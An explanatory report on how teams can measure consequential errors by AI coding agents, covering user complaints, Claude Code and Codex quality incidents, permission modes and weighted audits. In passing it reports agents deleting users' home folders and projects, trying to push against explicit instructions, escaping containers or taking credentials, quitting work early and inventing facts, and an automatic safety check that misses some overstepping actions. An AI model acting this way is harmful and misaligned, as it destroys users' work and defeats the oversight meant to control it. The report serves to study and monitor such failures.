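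When an agent deletes the local copy of a project, the developer usually downloads it again from a server or a colleague's machine. Any work that existed only on the damaged machine is lost unless there is a backup. The fresh copy's history shows neither the deletion nor a revert, so a team that counts reverts would miss this incident, yet it would count three if a developer reverted three changes to the wording of a button.

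The session record may disappear too. The tool behind Baumann and colleagues' dataset stores its records on a branch of the same repository, so destroying the object database would also destroy any records the developer hadn't yet uploaded. Hapuarachchi cites a user of Google's Gemini CLI who chose "allow always" for a stalled package installation, then watched the agent run a deletion command over their home folders. A similar deletion could erase Claude Code's transcripts of the session, which are normally stored in the user's home folder.

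Teams that want to count such errors need to send session logs to a separate machine while the agent is working. They can then look for deletion commands just before a session breaks off. They can also find cases with missing logs by looking for requests to restore a backup and for fresh downloads of a project by someone who already had a copy.

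## Problem reports from users

If an agent destroys the session log along with the user's files, the user's account may be the only record left. Users can also report damage they discover long after a session, when it is too late to decline a command or interrupt the agent. But writing a report takes more effort than pressing a key, so users probably leave most problems unreported, and those who do write may not be typical of all users.

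### What each channel can show

The table compares four channels. Its second column is a judgement about who typically uses each one.

| Channel | Typical users | Evidence | Link to a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback command or rating in the tool | People in the middle of a task | The conversation, technical data and often a comment | Direct, through an identifier |
| Public issue tracker | Developers willing to write up a problem | Software version, steps to reproduce the problem, sometimes log excerpts | Only if the reporter supplies an identifier or logs |
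| Support ticket | Paying customers and company administrators | Account, dates and correspondence | Through the account and time, or by asking the customer |
| Social media | Anyone, including people who don't use the tool | A short description, perhaps a screenshot | Usually none |

Feedback commands give engineers the most information. In October 2025, OpenAI rebuilt the one in Codex so that users could choose "bug", "good result", "bad result" or "other" and add a comment. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025), engineers could then trace a report to the conversation and the hardware that had processed it.

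In April 2026, a user on the forum Hacker News gave Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code (posting as bcherny), feedback identifiers for five problem sessions. Cherny compared the transcripts with the technical data. Every request in the sessions was set to high reasoning effort, so a recent change to the default setting couldn't be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. Cherny suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount of reasoning, but a user who tried it soon sent identifiers for new failures. The five sessions can't establish that the lack of reasoning caused the errors, because turns without reasoning may usually go well in sessions that nobody reports.

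Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that privacy controls limit its engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones users haven't submitted as feedback. A company studying its own developers can get around this limit, with their consent, by storing the session identifier in its problem form. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's optional traces then link each prompt to the tool calls that followed.

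Users often leave evidence out of public reports to protect private data. For example, Anthropic warns users not to attach Claude Code's memory snapshots to a public issue, because they contain the full conversation and login credentials.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three changes in the product.

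| Change | In effect | What users noticed | Internal tests before release | How the company recognised the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Showed a slight drop, which the company accepted in return for speed | Continued complaints persuaded it to reverse the change |
| Caching bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices | Missed it | Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause |
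| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code, though Anthropic cites no specific reports | Missed it in several weeks of testing | A broader set of tests showed a 3% drop |

Users began complaining soon after the company lowered the default effort, about a month before it reversed the decision. The company's own tests had already measured a drop, but the complaints showed that it had misjudged how much the drop would matter to users.

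The caching bug is a better example of users reporting a problem that tests missed. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal changes had hidden it in most of the sessions where engineers looked. Anthropic doesn't give the date of the first report that matched the bug, so we can't tell how early the warning came.

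User reports contributed less directly to finding the prompt change. Engineers were already investigating complaints when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran broader tests. Anthropic thanked people who used the feedback command or posted reproducible examples, saying they made it possible to find and fix the problems.

Anthropic hasn't released daily report counts, so its account doesn't show exactly when reports rose. It began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. It had said the same about early reports of three infrastructure bugs in August 2025. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive said in 2024 that people constantly complained of Claude getting worse, although the models mostly hadn't changed.

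A company's reply during an investigation doesn't reliably show whether users are right. On 6 April, Cherny attributed the reported changes mainly to deliberate product choices. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that he was asked whether he knew of any internal change that could have caused the decline, and he said there was none. The caching bug was active at the time, so an analyst who accepted his answer would have recorded accurate reports as false alarms.

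Users in the Hacker News thread *Issue* pointed out that an outside benchmark tracker also showed normal performance that day. But a small benchmark can easily miss such a fault. With 50 tasks a day and a pass rate near 50%, the daily margin of error is about 14 percentage points, far more than the 3% drop Anthropic later measured.

We can't use this case to estimate the sensitivity of complaints, because Anthropic looked for these faults in response to complaints. Anthropic also doesn't state in its account how many consequential errors the three faults caused.

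### Users who measured their own reactions

The best-known complaint included measurements. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed a GitHub issue based on 6,852 session files. She and a collaborator, Ben Vanik, had used Claude Code for demanding systems programming. A version of the analysis, benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), counts how often the user interrupted the agent:

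| Period in 2026 | Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | Which of the three changes were in effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 0.9 | None |
| 13 February to 7 March | 1.9 | Lower default effort, from 4 March |
| 8 to 23 March | 5.9 | Lower default effort |
| 24 March to 1 April | 11.4 | Lower default effort; caching bug, from 26 March |

Interruptions seem at first to be an excellent leading indicator. They had risen more than sixfold by the time the caching bug arrived, about two weeks before Anthropic restored the higher default.

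However, the dates don't match the known faults as closely. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo said her team had already been using the maximum effort setting for some time, so the lower default shouldn't have affected it. The caching bug came too late to explain the rise to 5.9. Claude may have gotten worse for a reason missing from Anthropic's account, or the interruptions may have increased for reasons unrelated to its quality.

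The team had also changed how it worked. In February it ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March it began running five to ten or more, across ten projects. The new projects may have been harder, or the agents may have needed more direction when several worked at once.

The baseline is also weak. Other figures in the analysis imply about 16,000 tool calls in the earliest period, so the rate of 0.9 rests on roughly 15 interruptions. The analysis lists only 1,498 requests to the model in all of February, which is hard to reconcile with that many tool calls in two weeks. Claude itself wrote the analysis, so anyone relying on the counts should first recompute them from the original logs.

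Vanik had also written a hook that stopped Claude from ending its work with phrases such as "good stopping point". It fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before, and the analysis proposes this kind of count as a leading indicator for all users. But the phrases in the hook came from specific incidents, so it may not have fired earlier only because nobody was running it yet. Searching the older transcripts for the same phrases would show whether Claude used them before 8 March.

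Another user in the Hacker News thread searched his own logs and found that he had sworn at Claude more often in the past week, at 2.1 times the per-message rate of the three weeks before. He said that either the model or his patience had degraded, and his count doesn't show which.

ao92265, in *30-Day Usage Insights*, examined 116 sessions from 15 April to 11 May and counted 47 wrong initial approaches and 40 cases of buggy first code. That period includes the prompt change, but totals for the whole month can't show whether problems were more common during those four days. To test a user signal against a short-lived fault, an analyst needs daily counts, the version of the tool, and the settings in use.

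### Codex complaints without one large fault

Public complaints about Codex increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's staff hadn't noticed a decline in performance, and its main product metrics showed no immediate sign of one. The company still assigned engineers to investigate full time for a week.

The engineers tested every version of the command-line tool from 0.40 onward, along with two months of prompt changes. They reviewed more than 100 code changes to the system that passes requests to the model. They also trained statistical models to check whether users were more likely to leave after using particular hardware, versions or settings. Tibo reports that they found no conclusive large fault that would explain a lasting decline.

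OpenAI did find several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the company removed it. A bug in how Codex chose words sometimes made it switch languages mid-sentence, but the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Some of the decline may have come from changes in how people used Codex rather than from new faults in the product. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues from there. More sessions were reaching this point, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary.

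Complaints about speed were also partly right. Codex's average response time had improved, but in a few reported sessions the model kept retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, which would make it seem slow to the user.

An investigation that finds no large fault doesn't prove there was none. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch describes a Codex bug that shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. He reported the bug's cause, with steps to reproduce it, on 8 January 2026. This is the finder's own account, and it doesn't show that the bug caused the autumn complaints. But it is a reason to record unexplained complaints as unresolved rather than as false alarms.

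### Why the number of complaints misleads

Public attention to a problem can peak after the problem has ended. A Reddit post about Laurenzo's analysis appeared on 11 April and reached a score of 2,179, according to AI Signal (2026). On 14 April, Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* described a growing debate. None of the three known faults was active between 11 and 15 April, at least for users who had installed the latest version. A chart of public complaints would have made it look as if Claude Code was still getting worse.

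Publicity can also prompt people to report real problems they had kept to themselves. Several users in the Hacker News thread wrote that they had blamed their own expectations or instructions until they saw the analysis. Because they posted after reading about the problem, the dates of their posts don't show when it began, though their logs might.

Complaints also prompt other users to complain. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, people replied "me too" and "same issue" to reports of hanging programs, suspected outages and poor answers, so ten such replies could describe ten different problems or one outage. Laurenzo's issue received more than 2,200 reactions, but a reaction takes one click and contains no evidence from a session.

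People who write long reports may use the tool in unusual ways. Laurenzo and Vanik had at times run more than 50 agents at once. Some other heavy users in the same thread noticed no decline, and two of them thought this was because they broke work into small steps. Satisfied users also have less reason to write, so people rarely open an issue to report that a checkpoint restored their files correctly.

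Users are most likely to report what they can see. In February, some complained that Claude Code thought for so long that its display looked frozen. Anthropic responded by lowering the default effort, which made the tool faster but reduced the quality of its work. In the shop, the developer might well have reported a frozen screen but didn't notice the pricing defect, and the customers who got items for free had little reason to complain.

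However, a complaint about an annoyance can point to a more serious fault. Anthropic believes the caching bug also caused separate reports of usage limits running out too quickly. A team that dismissed those reports as billing complaints would have missed a clue to the bug.

### Counting reproducible reports per active user

A team can reduce these biases by counting one user with one confirmed failure as one report:

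1. Keep reports that include a session identifier, logs, or steps that someone else can follow. Record when the failure happened as well as when the user reported it.
2. Merge repeated reports from the same user about the same failure. Leave out reactions and "me too" replies that add no evidence.
3. Try to reproduce each failure several times with the user's version and settings, then with an earlier version.
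4. Divide the number of reproduced reports by the number of active users in the same period.

The earlier version matters because agents make mistakes even when nothing has changed. If both versions fail equally often, the reported error is real, but the agent has not gotten worse. The numbers below are invented.

| | Ordinary week | Week with a popular post about the agent | Week with a faulty update |
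|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 20,000 | 22,000 | 24,000 |
| Complaints in all channels | 100 | 900 | 400 |
| Reports with enough evidence to test | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Reports left after merging repeats | 25 | 60 | 96 |
| Reproduced reports | 10 | 11 | 48 |
| Reproduced reports per 10,000 active users | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The rate of reproduced reports stays flat in the week of the popular post and quadruples after the faulty update. Someone who watched only the total number of reports would investigate the week of the post instead. The team should also count separate failures, because 48 users with the same bug need only one repair.

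Some failures are hard to reproduce. If a failure occurs in one run out of ten, five attempts will miss it 59% of the time. The caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a replay that skipped the wait would have worked normally. Reports that the team can't reproduce therefore belong in a separate column. If there are too many reports to test, the team can test a random sample each week.

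An average over all users can hide a fault that affects only a few. One of the August 2025 bugs initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. If a similar fault affected 0.8% of users, and they reported problems ten times as often as everyone else, the overall report rate would rise by only about 7%. Separate rates for each version, model and server type would make the tenfold increase visible, provided each group had enough reports.

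Teams should also compare reports with the dates of product changes. On 29 August 2025, a routine change sent more Claude requests to the wrong servers, and complaints about Claude jumped the same day. Anthropic says it didn't immediately connect the two, partly because it had no clear way to link reports to recent changes. A dated list of every change, including routine ones, would have made the match easier to spot.

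Changes to the reporting channel can also affect the number of reports. When OpenAI rebuilt Codex's feedback command, it also promoted the command to get more reports, so counts from before and after aren't comparable. Even with a stable channel, the team has to grade the severity of each reproduced failure to find the consequential errors.

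## How permission settings change the signals

Users can decline a command only if the agent asks for approval, and the permission mode determines when it asks. If a developer switches to a mode with fewer prompts, declined commands can almost disappear from the log even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. The switch can also affect other signals, because people who see fewer prompts have fewer chances to notice what the agent is doing.

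### What users can react to in each mode

Claude Code has six permission modes, and users can add their own rules to them. To interpret the log, an analyst mainly needs to know whether a person, a saved rule, an automatic check, or nothing screened an action before it ran.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. Every user signal can occur in this mode. If a session has no declined commands, either the user approved everything or the agent proposed nothing that needed approval. The log also records approvals, so the analyst can tell these cases apart.

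When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a type of command, Claude Code saves an allow-rule and runs matching commands without asking. Accept-edits mode also skips the prompt for a fixed set of actions, which includes editing files in the working directory and running common commands that move, copy or delete them. Users can still decline everything else. But when a command matches a saved rule, the lack of a rejection reflects a choice the user may have made months earlier about a different command.

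In auto mode, a model reviews actions in place of the user. File reads, edits inside the project and commands that match narrow allow-rules skip this review. If the review blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way. Users still see a few prompts, for example when one of their own rules requires a prompt, when a command would delete their home folder, or when the review has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. Many user declines in auto mode therefore come from sessions where something unusual has already happened, so the decline rate isn't comparable with that in Manual mode.

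A session without automatic denials can still contain errors. In Anthropic's tests, the check missed 17% of the 52 real actions where Claude overstepped. It also wouldn't have reviewed the edit that introduced the shop's pricing defect, because that edit was inside the project.

In bypass mode, Claude Code runs nearly everything immediately. It still prompts for a few actions, mostly commands covered by a user's own "ask" rules and deletions of critical folders. An analyst therefore can't use the absence of declines to judge the commands that ran.

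The table shows what would happen in each case to the command that would have emptied the shop's price table.

| Setting | What happens to the command | Signals that are missing | What a session without declines means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The developer sees it and can answer "No" | None | The developer approved every command that needed approval |
| Allow-rule that covers the command | It runs at once | Declines of any command the rule covers | The developer approved the other commands; nobody reviewed the ones the rule covers |
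| Automatic check | The check probably blocks it | Most declines | The check allowed the commands, or they skipped it |
| No checks | It runs at once | Nearly all declines | Nobody reviewed the commands |

In all four cases, users can interrupt, push back, restore checkpoints, revert commits and report problems if someone is present. But these reactions may come later than a declined prompt would have. If the command ran without a prompt, the developer's first reaction might be a message asking where the prices had gone. Anthropic also nudges Claude in auto mode to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so users may end up pushing back over a misunderstanding that a question would have settled.

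Claude Code denies some calls without a user's decision, and an analyst should leave these denials out of the count of user declines. Teams often run it from scripts with no user to react, and by default it then denies any call that would need approval. The "don't ask" mode does the same in a terminal session. In auto and bypass modes, newer versions also deny a critical deletion if nobody answers the terminal prompt within two minutes.

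The mode can also change partway through a session. Since version 2.1.247, prompts for shell commands can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Users can make the same switch when they approve a plan. In either case, one approval can end nearly all prompts for the rest of the session.

### Which prompts users still see

By June 2026, many Claude Code users had already turned off some of their prompts. Anthropic reports three figures:

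- 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands.
- 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These figures overlap and use different units, so we can't add them up to get the share of commands that ran without a prompt. The 62% also includes people who used bypass mode only once.

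Most of the allow-rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python. Together these groups make up 48 of the 49.5 percentage points. Anthropic considers the second kind of rule almost equivalent to the first, because an agent can write a Python script that deletes files or empties a database. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week, which would gradually reduce declines even if the agent and the users' judgement stayed the same.

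The prompts that remain after a developer sets permission rules aren't a random sample of the agent's commands. People tend to write rules for the commands they see most often, which leaves prompts for the less familiar ones. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts in a week and declines 3% of them, one of the 80 for Python scripts and two of the 20 for other commands. The developer then allows all Python scripts to run without a prompt. The next week, the agent proposes the same commands, and the developer declines two of 20, or 10%. The number of declines has fallen by a third, the decline rate has more than tripled, and the script the developer would have declined now runs.

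The users who keep permission prompts on also differ from those who turn them off. They may be more cautious, or they may work on systems where a mistake would do more damage. Some people who use bypass mode run the agent in an isolated container, as Anthropic recommends, where it can do little harm. The 3% of prompts that users decline therefore reflects only the prompts that still appear and the users who still see them, and we can't apply it to all the commands an agent runs.

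### The change of default in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team. People who had set a different default kept it, though some saw a one-time prompt about switching. The default did not change for teams whose administrator had fixed it. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through Anthropic's API still had to choose auto mode themselves.

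Any series of declined commands that includes users on the affected plans has a break at this point. Suppose a company has 1,000 sessions a week with 20 permission prompts each, and users decline 3% of the prompts. After the change, 60% of the sessions stop showing prompts. The agent makes 40 consequential errors in both the week before the change and the week after.

| | Before | After, if everyone declines 3% | After, if those who switch had declined 1% and the others 6% |
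|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with prompts | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Prompts | 20,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Declined commands | 600 | 240 | 480 |
| Declines per session | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Declines per prompt | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Consequential errors | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In the middle column, declines per session fall by 60% although errors haven't changed. A manager who saw only that figure might think the agent had become much safer. Measuring declines per prompt removes this false improvement.

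The last column shows why dividing declines by prompts isn't always enough. The users who switch to auto mode in this example had seldom declined anything, so removing their prompts doubles the average declines per prompt. Declines per session fall by 20%, and neither change has anything to do with errors.

The break also falls on different days for different users. According to Anthropic's guide, auto mode became the built-in default only from version 2.1.228, or 2.1.233 on Windows, so people who updated late also switched late. From version 2.1.283, it became the default for terminal sessions and VS Code on every plan, which creates a second break for Enterprise customers. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. An analyst should therefore find the date when each user's sessions first opened in auto mode by default, rather than use 14 August for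 everyone.

### How to keep the figures comparable

Four repairs help, and a team will usually need all of them.

Teams should report these signals separately for each permission mode. Claude Code exports an event when the permission mode changes. According to Anthropic, the event records the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger. An analyst can use these events to split a session at each switch and count signals within each part. But a session that stays in its starting mode has no such event, so the team needs another record of the starting mode. The simplest solution is for an administrator to set the same starting mode for everyone and write down the date.

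The source "config" in a decision event can't replace this record, because it doesn't show whether the mode or something else settled the matter.

**Divide by the opportunities to object.** The denominator should be the number of times a user could have reacted in that way:

| Signal | Divide by |
|---|---|
| Declined commands | Permission prompts shown |
| Rejected plans | Plans shown |
| Interruptions | Turns, or hours during which the agent was working |
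| Pushback | Agent turns followed by another user message |
| Reverts | Commits the agent made |

Auto mode makes this more important because it can change the amount of work as well as the number of prompts. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests. If people revert the same share of pull requests as before, each user will have about 25% more reverts. The agent may also work longer before it stops, so interruptions might rise per turn but not per hour of work.

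Prompt counts can also change for technical reasons. On 12 September, Anthropic fixed a bug that had made Claude Code ask for permission to run read-only Git commands. Users presumably approved nearly all of these requests, which would have lowered the decline rate until the fix.

**Automatic denials are best kept in their own series.** Like rejections by a rule, denials by the check in auto mode don't measure users' judgement, and some are mistakes. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial.

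The software company Gusto found a denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. That may be right, but mistaken denials alone could produce the same figure if sessions had around 26 checked actions each. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked commands to tell which explanation is correct. Claude Code also lists recently blocked actions and lets users approve them for another attempt. A record of those approvals would help identify mistaken denials, although users can also approve dangerous actions.

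A denial may also come from an earlier user instruction. If a developer writes "don't push", the check blocks pushes even when its usual rules would allow them. These denials are probably among the most useful, because they show the agent trying to break an explicit instruction. The analyst should count them once per instruction, since the agent may try several times.

The number of automatic denials also depends on the version. Anthropic's list of changes for autumn 2026 includes several that would affect it:

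| Date of release | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Auto mode gets a new rule against escaping from containers and taking cloud credentials | More denials |
| 2 September | Unattended runs get an option to deny anything that would need a prompt | More denials that involve no judgement of risk |
| 3 September | Anthropic withdraws a change that had blocked an ordinary build command under some users' file-reading rules | Fewer mistaken denials |
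| 6 November | Terminal sessions get a setting that denies calls instead of showing prompts | Fewer prompts, more denials |

Comparing the same users over time prevents a change in who sees prompts from looking like a change in the agent. For users who switched to auto mode, the team should compare signals that exist in both modes, such as reverts per commit. For those who kept Manual mode, it can compare declines per prompt.

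Other things change over the same weeks, including the models. Teams whose administrator had fixed the default can serve as a comparison group, because they may have received the same new models without the new mode. Suppose reverts per 100 commits rise from 4.0 to 5.0 in teams that switched and from 4.0 to 4.8 in teams that didn't. Auto mode would then account for only 0.2 of the 1.0 increase, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The team can partly check that assumption by comparing the groups' trends before August.

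The change in the default affects everyone on a plan at about the same time. Individual users also tend to move towards automatic approval as they gain experience, so even a company with fixed settings and little staff turnover should repeat the comparison regularly.

### Harm in manual and automatic sessions

If auto mode reduces both prompts and harm, declines and actual errors could both fall after the switch. Anthropic has published some evidence about harm. It graded sessions from May and June 2026 on the two scales described earlier, for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The share was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level the company tested.

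These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. They therefore aren't base rates for ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it examined in each mode or what share of all sessions the pipeline flagged.

Without those numbers, the selection could explain the whole gap. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with severe harm. Suppose the pipeline flags all the harmful sessions and some harmless ones, for a total of 1,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode. Severe harm would then appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions but only 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The pipeline might flag more auto mode sessions if they run longer, or if dangerous commands trigger flags even when the check has blocked them.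 It could also flag fewer, in which case auto mode's advantage would be larger than the published figures suggest.

Users in the study had also chosen their mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. Anyone who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally will do some of their most dangerous work in Manual mode. More severe harm in manual sessions might therefore come from the more dangerous work rather than the method of approval.

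It is also unclear how many actions a person approved in the "manual" sessions. Nearly half of command-line users had an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without approval in Manual mode. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. If the manual group included sessions with such rules, the study partly compared an automatic check with no check.

The grading is also uncertain, because a model did it and its agreement with people is unknown. If the grading model and the automatic check miss the same kinds of harm, auto mode will look safer than it is. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it supported the new default.

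Still, the company's experiment with testers found a difference in the same direction, and it had different weaknesses. Auto mode may well prevent more harm than manual approval does in practice. But a team shouldn't assume that its errors fell by 60% when it switched, or use 2.4% as an estimate of how often auto mode does severe damage.

### Editors and the command line

Where people use an agent also affects how closely they can follow its work. In an editor, the agent's changes appear next to the code, while on the command line people often hand over a larger task and look at the result later. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 misalignment episodes per user turn in editors and 0.051 on the command line, but they didn't compare permission modes.

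The comparison looks different with another denominator. The first, third and fourth rows of the table below come directly from the study's percentages. The others are calculated from its totals, assuming that the rates per turn are total episodes divided by total turns.

| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per 100 user turns | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Episodes per 100 sessions | About 85 | About 68 |
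| Share of damaging episodes with damage beyond the code or task itself | 16% | 41% |
| Share of damaging episodes with damage to outside systems | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| Episodes with damage beyond the code, per 100,000 user turns | About 190 | About 160 |
| Episodes with damage beyond the code, per 10,000 sessions | About 125 | About 215 |

The editor rate is 2.6 times the command-line rate per turn, but only about 1.25 times per session, because command-line sessions contain more turns. A larger share of command-line damage reached the wider project, its configuration or outside systems, such as publishing the wrong page on a live website or committing work to the wrong branch. This kind of damage was about 1.7 times as common per session on the command line as in the editor, but no more common per turn.

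If a team moves its developers from an editor to the command line, pushback per turn could therefore fall sharply while each session becomes more likely to damage something outside the code. The estimates of damage outside the code are rough because they come from only about 15 episodes in editors and 34 on the command line.

Tang and colleagues suggest that command-line agents do more of this damage because they handle a wider range of tasks, including deployment and version control. They also caution that the comparison isn't causal. Cursor accounts for most of the editor sessions in which the agent is known, and Claude Code for most of the command-line sessions. The command-line sessions also come mostly from later months, when episodes had become less frequent overall. The study doesn't count mistakes that developers fix without telling the agent. Such fixes are easiest in an editor,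 so the true rate there may be even higher.

When the comparison was limited to sessions saved by SpecStory, broken constraints were still more common on the command line than in editors (44.75% of episodes against 32.26%), and faulty implementations were still more common in editors. This makes it less likely that the two data sources caused the difference, but the agents and tasks still differed between the command line and editors.

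A company could run its own, fairer test of permission modes by randomly assigning developers to start in Manual or auto mode, since administrators can set the starting mode. It would leave out teams whose work is too dangerous for an experiment. Some developers would switch modes, but the analyst should keep them in their original group because they may differ from those who don't switch. The company would then use independent sources to count consequential errors in both groups, because counting declined commands would only show which group saw more prompts.

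## Estimating the errors that no user reacted to

Reviewers have limited time, so a team that wants to count consequential errors will usually start with the sessions in which a user complained, interrupted the agent or reverted its work. If the team reviews only those sessions, it can't estimate how many errors users missed, because every error it finds will come from a session in which a user reacted. Users will appear to have reacted to 100% of errors, even if they overlooked nine out of ten.

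### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which shows whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. They therefore know little about cancer in men below the threshold, and can't work out what share of all cancers the test finds.

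In 1983, Begg and Greenes warned that leaving out unverified cases can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy, and they derived a way to adjust for it. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, they also reviewed 145 studies of medical tests from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias their authors hadn't recognised.

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive value stays unbiased if the choice of cases to verify depends only on the test result. A team that grades a random sample of sessions with pushback can therefore trust the share in which it finds a consequential error. If it grades only the sessions where the user sounded angriest, that share will probably be higher than the share for all sessions with pushback.

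### A weighted audit

To find out what the signal misses, reviewers also have to grade sessions without it:

1. List every session in the period and mark the ones that have the signal, using a definition fixed in advance.
2. Draw one random sample from the sessions with the signal and another from the sessions without it. The team can sample the two groups at different rates.
3. Mix the samples, and have reviewers grade each session for consequential errors without knowing which group it came from.
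4. For each group, divide the number of sessions by the number graded. This gives the weight, the number of sessions that each graded session represents.
5. Multiply the errors found in each group by its weight, and calculate sensitivity and the other rates from the results.

For the third step, the team has to hide both the user's objections and the agent's replies to them, because a reply such as "You're right, I shouldn't have touched the rounding module" also reveals that the user objected.

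Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions, of which 5,000 have a signal. The table shows an invented audit, where "errors" means sessions with at least one consequential error.

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions graded | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Errors found | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Weight | 10 | 95 | |
| Estimated errors | 500 | 950 | 1,450 |

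The signal marks about 500 of 1,450 errors, a sensitivity of 34%. An error is ten times as common in a session with a signal, but nearly two thirds of all errors are in sessions where nobody reacted, because there are 19 times as many of those sessions.

The weights matter as much as the second sample. Reviewers found 50 of their 60 errors in sessions with a signal, so an analyst who left out the weights would report a sensitivity of 83%.

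| | Only sessions with a signal | Both samples, no weights | Both samples, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 83% | 34% |
| False alarm rate | 100% | 31% | 4.6% |
| Predictive value | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The unweighted figures also overstate the false alarm rate, because they leave out most of the error-free sessions in which the user did not react. Verification bias therefore makes the signal look better at detecting errors, but more prone to false alarms, than it is.

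Begg and Greenes proposed an adjustment that follows the same logic. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how it uses the proportion of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many unverified patients have it. This works only if verified and unverified patients with the same test result are alike. Random sampling makes them alike on average, but choosing records for convenience usually doesn't.

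For example, the company may already have investigated 200 of the 95,000 sessions without a signal, after customer complaints or server failures, and found consequential errors in 40 of them. An analyst who applied that 20% rate to all 95,000 would estimate 19,000 missed errors and a sensitivity of under 3%. That estimate would be worse than none, because the company chose those 200 sessions after something had gone wrong and they don't represent the rest.

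### How uncertain the estimate is

The estimate of 950 missed errors is based on only ten errors in 1,000 sessions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which means between 460 and 1,740 missed errors.

To get an interval for sensitivity, an analyst can work with the logarithm of the ratio between caught and missed errors, here 500/950. Its standard error is approximately

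√(0.9/50 + 0.99/10) = 0.34.

The first term comes from the 50 errors with a signal and the second from the ten without. Converted back, the 95% interval for sensitivity is about 21% to 51%. The ten errors without a signal contribute roughly 85% of the variance, so grading more sessions with a signal would barely narrow the interval.

If reviewers graded 4,000 quiet sessions instead of 1,000 and found 40 errors, the interval would shrink to between 26% and 44%, which is still wide for four times the reading. Even if they found no errors in 1,000 quiet sessions, the true rate could be about 0.3%, or 285 missed errors, which would put sensitivity at 64%.

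*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports this problem when there are few false negatives, which are cases that the test misses. In the audit, these are the ten errors without a signal. A team should therefore publish the number of these errors next to the sensitivity, so that readers can see how little evidence may support the percentage.

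Grading mistakes can matter even more than sample size. Suppose reviewers wrongly report a consequential error in one of every 200 sound sessions. About five of the ten errors in the quiet sample would then be false, against two of the 50 in the other sample, and the true sensitivity would be about 50% rather than the estimated 34%. A second reviewer should check every apparent error, which in this audit means rereading only 60 sessions. Overlooked errors distort the sensitivity estimate less. If reviewers miss half of the errors in both samples, the estimate does not change, but the company has twice as many errors as it thinks.

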